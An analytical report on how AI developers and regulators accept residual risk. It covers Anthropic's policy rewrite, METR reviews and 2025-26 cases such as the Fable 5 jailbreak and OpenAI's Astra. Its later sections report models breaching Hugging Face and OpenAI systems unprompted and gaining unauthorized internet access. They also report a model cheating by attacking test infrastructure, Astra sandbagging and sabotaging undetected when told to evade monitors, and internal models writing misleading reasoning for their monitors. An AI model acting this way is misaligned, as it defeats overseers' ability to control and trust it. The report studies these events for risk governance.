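Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the true yearly risk of an attack is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, which would raise the expected toll to 5,000 lives. The overall average is then 950, still slightly fewer than the lives lost by making the repair. A two-week study would have a 50% chance of revealing the higher risk if it exists, but would lose about 77 lives by delaying research. The study therefore has a 5% chance of leading the company to make a repair that saves 4,000 lives on balance, an average of 200 lives saved. That makes it worth doing, as long as it takes no more than about five weeks.

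A study of rare failures is useful only if its result could change the release decision. A company that would release the model whatever the study found has no reason to pay for it, except to appear diligent.

In August 2026, after one of its models breached Hugging Face and early signs suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's plan to keep its largest run on hold while it did smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Smaller runs can provide evidence using less compute, but a larger model may develop abilities that the smaller ones lack.

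### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is much harsher about developers' evidence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it in their own names, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published it. They reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. None of the policies stated how much residual risk was acceptable or set out a process for estimating it.

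Their objection concerns the total risk, including dangers nobody has listed. They want developers to estimate the chance of failure at each of three steps: anticipating a dangerous ability, detecting it, and containing it. If a model has such an ability and each chance is 5%, the chance that at least one step fails is about 14%. A reader would not guess that total from three separate chapters that each report a low risk.

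Collman and colleagues also argue that developers write as if their tests measured what a model can do. A test shows what the testers got the model to do, and a user with better methods may get it to do more. Google DeepMind's policy described protections for models "reaching" a critical level, but the accurate wording was models the company had assessed as reaching it. Collman and colleagues add that covering 99% of the weak points may stop only 1% of attacks by a skilled adversary.

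Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. The company had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They reply that Anthropic could have justified the omission with a reasoned estimate that the risk was below some figure, but not by saying that it didn't understand the risk. In their view, a poorly understood danger should add to the estimate of total risk.

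The best objection to numerical risk estimates is that they can hide uncertainty and create false precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. There is no historical record from which to estimate the probability of, for example, losing control of an AI system. If one expert puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the average is about 1 in 2,000. A board that saw only the average would not know that its experts disagreed by a factor of 10,000. A developer can also act without a numerical estimate, as OpenAI did when it tightened controls because it could not rule out a dangerous ability in Astra.

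Some of the criticisms also apply less well than they once did. Collman and colleagues wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of release, and they saw no principled reason to expect that to change. But in July 2026, FAR.AI tried low-effort attacks on four models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them. Anthropic now states the remaining risk in its risk reports and lists ways it could be wrong.

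The reply is a good argument against publishing a single number, but developers could publish both experts' estimates and their reasons. Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that critics would attack any figures the companies gave, and answer that the purpose of publishing them is largely to invite such criticism. They note that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, along with the levels at which it would halt.

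Developers who won't publish probabilities can still allow for what their tests miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin that covers weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users get around. If a score of 60% on a weapons test marks the danger level, and better prompting might add 15 points, the developer should strengthen its safeguards at 45%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out such a margin. Anthropic dropped its margin because it had no reliable way to calculate one, but a developer without a margin is in effect assuming that its tests missed nothing.

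## Whether benefits, rivals' models and outside approval can justify the risk

A model may still pose a serious risk after its developer has tested it and written a safety case. A developer that wants to release the model anyway may argue that the benefits are worth the risk, that rivals' models already pose the same risk, or that someone with the authority to accept the risk has done so.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

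When a regulator weighs an insulin app's benefits against its harms, both fall on the same group of patients. In the earlier example, the app seriously harmed two of its users and kept 30 out of hospital. Nobody knows in advance which two will be harmed, so every patient has a reason to accept the risk, and anyone who doesn't accept it can decline the app.

An organization that runs a flawed system also bears much of the risk itself. The pensions agency loses money and working time if attackers hijack its e-mail assistant, so its authorizing official has a motive to be careful. But some of the loss falls on pensioners whose bank details leak, and they had no say in whether the agency used the assistant.

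With a general AI model, the people who suffer the worst harm may never have used it. The biology model described earlier saves 2,000 lives a year but carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Suppose the vaccines it helps develop reach only a billion people in rich countries, while the attack could kill anyone.

| | People | Lives saved per year | Average deaths per year |
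|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that get the vaccines | 1 billion | 2,000 | 12.5 |
| All other countries | 7 billion | 0 | 87.5 |
| World | 8 billion | 2,000 | 100 |

Worldwide, the benefits of release outweigh the risks by 20 to 1, but seven billion people take on a risk and get no benefit. The company could improve the distribution without making the model safer. If cheap doses meant that 100 of the 2,000 lives saved were in the other countries, both groups would be better off on average. A benefit-risk determination that reports only the world total would leave out both the uneven distribution and the way to improve it.

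Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes "the perspective of the world at large" and does not require a breakdown of effects by group. When Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals, it also counts its ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the benefits of going ahead. That benefit may be real, but any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can claim it, and few developers would deny that they are more responsible.

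Developers cannot ask eight billion people for consent, and requiring it would block most technologies, so societies usually have a public authority decide on everyone's behalf. Who approves a release therefore matters more for a general AI model than for an insulin app, whose users can refuse it.

### The risk that rivals already pose

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what other available systems already pose. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 1% a year when no capable model is available, and two companies each have a similar model ready to release.

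| Models on the market | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| Company A's only | 2.0% |
| Company B's only | 2.0% |
| Both | 2.1% |

The second model adds little because most people who would misuse it can already misuse the first. Company B can truthfully say that its release adds only 0.1 percentage points if A's model is already available, and A can say the same if B's is. Their two figures add up to 0.2 points, but the models together add 1.1, so neither company takes responsibility for the other 0.9.

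The argument still has some force. If B withdraws its model alone, the risk falls only from 2.1% to 2.0%, and B's customers lose all of the model's benefits. Some leading models are also far harder to jailbreak than others, as FAR.AI's cost estimates showed, so people who want forbidden answers tend to try the easiest ones first. If a rival has published its model's weights, nobody can take them back.

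Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" describes the risks from published weights much better than those from a rival's hosted model, which the rival could fix or a regulator could restrict. A company that accepts a risk because a rival's model already poses it should therefore name that model, and reopen the decision if the model becomes safer or leaves the market.

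A company that counts only the risk its model adds should count benefits the same way. If rivals' models would save 1,900 of the 2,000 lives anyway, the new release saves 100 more. Claiming all 2,000 would bias the comparison in the company's favour.

The argument becomes more dangerous when developers use it one after another. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of an attack by 5% of its previous level, for example from 1% to 1.05%.

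| Releases | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 11.5% |

Four developers that each release a model every three months would together release 50 models in just over three years. All 50 could pass a test that allowed an increase of up to 5%, because each new model becomes part of the background against which the next is measured.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If regulators compared every model with the risk on one chosen date and allowed total risk to rise by at most 25%, the fifth release would fail. Its developer could fairly complain that the model was no worse than the previous four, so someone would have to decide in advance how to divide the allowance.

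Device clearance by equivalence has the same weakness, as UpDoc's descent from a lung calculator suggests, but it has protections that the AI argument lacks. The FDA let the older device onto the market and can act against it, whereas a rival's AI model may have had no approval except from the rival's own executives. A device maker must also submit data to support the comparison, while an AI developer often knows little about a rival's safeguards. Finally, a patient who switches insulin apps replaces one risk with a similar one, but an attacker who gets a second AI model can still use the first, so releasing the second can add to the risk.

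### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic based its earlier policy on absolute risk. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could not train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The promise had an exception, and GovAI describes how Anthropic broadened it. The first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards while making the case to the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

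In February 2026 Anthropic moved its discussion of competition from the footnote to the introduction. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

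Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now only recommends that the industry have security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. It still promises delay in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated research.

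| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
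| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise of delay |

Anthropic rewrote the policy to deal with the situation in the last row, but does not list it as a scenario. The promises also lapse when Anthropic lacks the information to tell which situation applies, which it admits will often happen. With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI responded to uncertainty by tightening controls. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the choice to its executives.

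Extra rules apply when rivals' models help to justify a decision. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how much that comparison affected its assessment
- what good comes of continuing
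- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

The policy does not define "major role". Executives who wanted to avoid this step could also conclude that the absolute risk was low, because then they would not need the argument about rivals. The approval rule therefore works only if the company's estimates of absolute risk are sound.

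### The dispute over the change

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on for important decisions. Another critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees presented the policy as binding. On this view, a rule that a company can rewrite as soon as it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment, and if the promise depended on competitors, the company should have said so prominently.

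GovAI argues that Anthropic's old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have shown governments that a leading company considered the danger serious. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would have much less effect. Other companies may also copy the weaker promise without adopting the new reporting. GovAI adds that Anthropic's reasoning implies it should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made commitments that required little sacrifice and didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

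Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He has also said he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

His defence begins with the purpose of the original policy, which he always regarded as a first version. He expected a completely new kind of risk management to change fundamentally, and he hoped early commitments would build a consensus that governments could turn into law. He had also written publicly that such commitments could include escape clauses. Political support then fell well short of his hopes. Without it, he thinks a company that pauses alone gives up influence and gains little safety.

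He also argues that the old rules distorted the company's judgment. Anthropic faced very expensive safeguards, or a halt, if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a reason not to declare it. And some of the security that the most advanced models might need is not currently achievable by any company, in his view. (Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is hardly a neutral judge. That doesn't make the arguments wrong.)

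Disagreement about whether Anthropic should pause alone comes partly from different estimates of how others would respond. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and that it would fall to 2% if Anthropic's pause led governments to slow every developer. Suppose also that if nobody followed, Anthropic would lose influence over safety and the chance would rise to 5.2%. Pausing would then reduce the overall risk if the chance that others follow were above about 6%. People who think a pause would shock governments into action will put that chance higher than people who have watched safety bills fail. The 5.2% is just as uncertain, because it depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier.

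GovAI compares three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. It prefers the third, partly because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much its model adds to the risk. GovAI viewed the rewrite negatively at first, but more favourably after reading it closely. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause as the default and let the board and the trust approve each departure in public. That would have recognised competition as a possible excuse while keeping the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic would still have been tempted to understate the added risk, as it is under the new policy.

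The critics are more convincing about the broken promise than about the safety of the old policy. People had relied on the promise, and its most important condition should not have been in a footnote. But a company that believes pausing alone would make the world less safe was always likely to avoid keeping that promise, and explaining the change publicly is better than quietly making an exception.

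### Executives, officials and regulators

The three kinds of decision-maker in this report have different reasons to say no.

| | Company executive | Authorizing official | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from saying yes | Revenue and a lead over rivals | A useful tool for the agency | No share of the profit |
| Cost of a wrong yes | Damages, up to what the company owns | Harm to the agency, and personal responsibility for the decision | Public blame, but rarely any compensation to pay |
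| Power to refuse | Over the company's own products | Over one system, even if it is already running | Over every seller in its territory, as far as the law allows |

Liability can make an executive careful, but it works badly for harms too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average cost to the world is $100 million a year. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its own average cost is at most $10 million. If the release earns $50 million a year and has no other benefits, the company gains at least $40 million a year on average, while the world as a whole loses $50 million. An honest executive may still refuse to release the model, but refusing would go against the shareholders' interest.

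An authorizing official is closer to the harm because the agency running the system suffers when the system fails. The official can impose conditions on that agency but has no power over what the developer sells to others.

Regulators can protect people who never chose the product, but they are biased toward caution because the public sees the patients injured by a bad device and seldom those who suffered while a good one awaited approval. An AI regulator would also know less about a model than its developer does.

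Anthropic's trust falls in between, because its outside members can withhold approval when the decision rests on marginal risk. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not used their power to request an outside review of the August report, and that they should at least do so next time.

### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

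Signatories must set acceptance criteria for four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They normally do this with risk tiers, which they must define in terms of what a model can do and be able to measure. At least one tier has to lie beyond what the model has reached. For the biology model, a developer might define these three:

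1. The model explains textbook biology.
2. It can guide a graduate through making a known pathogen.
3. It can help experts design a new one.

The developer then states what makes each tier acceptable. For example, it might accept the second tier only if specialists need more than 100 hours to get past the filters. It must justify the criteria and add the safety margin described earlier. It may go ahead only if it finds that the risks meet those criteria. Otherwise, it must strengthen the safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

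The developer still chooses the criteria, as a device maker does under ISO 14971, but must explain its choice to a regulator. The code also normally calls for independent evaluators, unless the developer's model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. This exception is a form of device equivalence, with the useful condition that the developer must know the older model's capabilities and safeguards well. A developer will know its own earlier models that well, but rarely a rival's hosted model.

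Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require safeguards, and restrict a model's sale or order its recall. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission will often reach its own view only after people have started using it.

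California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

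The law sets no acceptable level of risk, requires no outside audit and gives no official the power to approve or block a launch. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

Still, a developer that breaks the framework it publishes for the state now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment, so it has some reason to leave ambitious promises out. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a breach of that policy would not automatically break California's law.

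### What METR found that readers of the August report could not

Anthropic's August Risk Report is a test of what outside reviewers add when they can't block anything. The company said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative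 than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97. But the measurements can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the company's policy attached consequences to reaching 2. A reader who saw "not yet" could not have guessed how close the estimate was, or that Anthropic thought it might already be past the threshold. Whatever the reason for the wording, Karnofsky's point about the incentive not to declare a threshold seems to apply even without a promise to pause.

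METR then made its own estimate, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, all provided by Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but the newer internal models made that reading untenable.

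An outside review by METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR expected the company to revise the public text.

These reviews have varied in independence. For the pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) worked unpaid and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By November, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

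Anthropic used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. Mowshowitz nonetheless suggested that Congress should subpoena the full version.

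Review also takes time. METR's assessment of the 15 July models appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. If the rate of progress had doubled, Anthropic made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously would have made in more than seven months.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had just written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that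 Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

For a dramatic acceleration of this kind, the 2025 policy would have required at least enough security to stop hostile states from stealing the model, though the comparison is approximate because the old threshold was defined somewhat differently. The current policy requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development work and submit its Risk Reports to outside review, but requires it to stop only if one of the policy's two delay scenarios applies.

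METR could not have made Anthropic stop either. The European Commission could demand evidence that Anthropic had not made public, at least for models on the European market, and could restrict those models if the evidence showed a serious enough risk. The Commission's power over models that a company uses only for its own research is much less clear, and those models mattered most to METR's conclusion.

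## What developers did with their riskiest models in 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several models they considered unusually dangerous. The accounts show what each company feared, what it blocked, and what it considered enough to justify a release.

### Claude Opus 4: protections before proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it feared that the model might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a TIME report that safety evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build bioweapons.

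In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed its stronger protections. It used them anyway, because its policy at the time required them when it could not rule out that a model had reached the capability threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing them for future models even though its previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, so they were ready at launch.

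The protections consisted of filters and stronger security. Some filters blocked dangerous answers in real time, while slower, more powerful ones looked for jailbreaks afterwards. The security measures protected the model's weights from theft by sophisticated criminals, whereas the older measures aimed to stop only opportunistic thieves. Most customers would have noticed little, because the filters covered a narrow set of weapons questions. Acting on weak evidence had few downsides in this case, which helps explain why Anthropic did not wait for better evidence.

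Some risk remained, and Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks. It also gave some users access without the filters, so safety in those cases depended on choosing the users well. The security standard was not designed to stop a hostile state.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking only a small selection of bioweapons questions was enough, because newer models could do more real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might use them for risky research. In August, it disclosed the 11-month gap in its filtering of contractors' chats.

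### Claude Mythos Preview: selected organizations only

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security specialists and companies that maintain critical software, because it feared that criminals would use the model to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let participants look for and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

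The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos made a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore had good evidence for some of its concerns.

Filters like those on Opus 4 were harder to use here. Few customers ask how to grow a pathogen, but many programmers ask AI models to find flaws in their code, and a criminal's request can look the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not considered any existing safeguards sufficient. Restricting access meant that Anthropic did not have to tell good requests from bad ones, though an employee of a partner organization could still misuse the model.

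Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". It did not set a test score for that condition, so outsiders could not have known in advance what would satisfy it.

### Claude Fable 5: the same model with different filters

In less than three months, Anthropic decided it had met the condition. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. On 9 June 2026, it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, was for the Glasswing partners. It also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology filters.

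When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filters also react to attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A hacker caught by the filters still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, but not the abilities that made Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use.

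Anthropic published a good deal of evidence for the filters:

- Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to get round the filters.
- An outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them.
- Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak.
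- The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

The last result is the most informative because AISI's specialists got partway in little time. The 1,000 hours are therefore weaker evidence about the filters than they seem. A skilled attacker with several months might well have succeeded.

Anthropic openly accepted this risk. It wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used them at scale. To help detect attacks, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. This approach helps less with biology, where one answer may be enough to cause harm, but Anthropic blocked biology more broadly at first, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

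### The export order

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models.

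Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had added almost no danger. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This marginal-risk argument is especially persuasive because Anthropic compared specific outputs instead of guessing what rivals' models might do. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

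The bypass had also reached only what Anthropic calls its safety margin, the many probably harmless requests that its filters deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones slip through. A jailbreak that unlocks only routine defensive work gets past the filter but doesn't unlock what the filter was mainly meant to stop.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

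Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the government and Anthropic could at least have debated the score before every user lost access.

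Over the summer, Anthropic relaxed some of the restrictions, including most of its biology blocks. At the start of September, it released updated versions of both models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the updates addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

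OpenAI feared cyberattacks by Astra's users and by Astra itself. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

By 1 September, the evidence that Astra had dangerous abilities was strong. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

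OpenAI then had to show that it could release such a model safely. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop the task. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

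To test whether Astra would misbehave unprompted, OpenAI gave it extremely hard tasks in a simulated environment where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

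These results are encouraging, but a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence if the model can evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reported that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said that Astra did these things mainly when instructed to, and that it broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

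The monitors rely partly on that written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had already noted research showing that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Astra's results suggest that the problem was growing despite this.

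OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, which left outsiders almost no time to examine the case for release. When it made the designation, OpenAI declined to say exactly when the model would come out, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a further product for cybersecurity agents, GPT-6 Cyber.

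### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's two pauses differ from the other cases because the company stopped work on models before anyone outside could use them.

The first followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume.

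The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave OpenAI time for further changes, which it described in August. Code written by models would run in stronger isolation, and a single compromised component should no longer be enough to give a model unauthorized internet access. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but would now monitor all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol. Safety research moved to the new environments first.

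OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once these and other requirements were in place, but held back some smaller experiments. The remaining risk was that the new barriers would also have gaps. From 20 September to 1 October, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

After the second pause, OpenAI removed all live internet access from frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is simpler than relying on a monitor to detect every bad connection, but it may make it harder to train models for work that requires the web.

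OpenAI also changed when it asks for evidence. Its September guidelines apply during training, and by November it also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first check now comes during development, which is the right place for it if a model can harm outsiders while still in training.

In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's models had also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world during internal tests. The two companies may have had good reasons to respond differently, for instance if Anthropic's incidents were less serious or easier to contain, but their public statements don't give enough detail to tell.

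### The dispute over unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that by November, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors.

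Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

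Accounts from two dozen unnamed people don't show how common the worry is, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But at least one has spoken under his own name. According to Fortune, Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building.

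Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data. Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from asking it for help with weapons or attack code. But employees still give it tasks, tools and access to real systems, so the company has deployed it to its own staff. If Anthropic trains later models on some of the data Model 2 produces, a flaw in Model 2 could affect customers who never used it.

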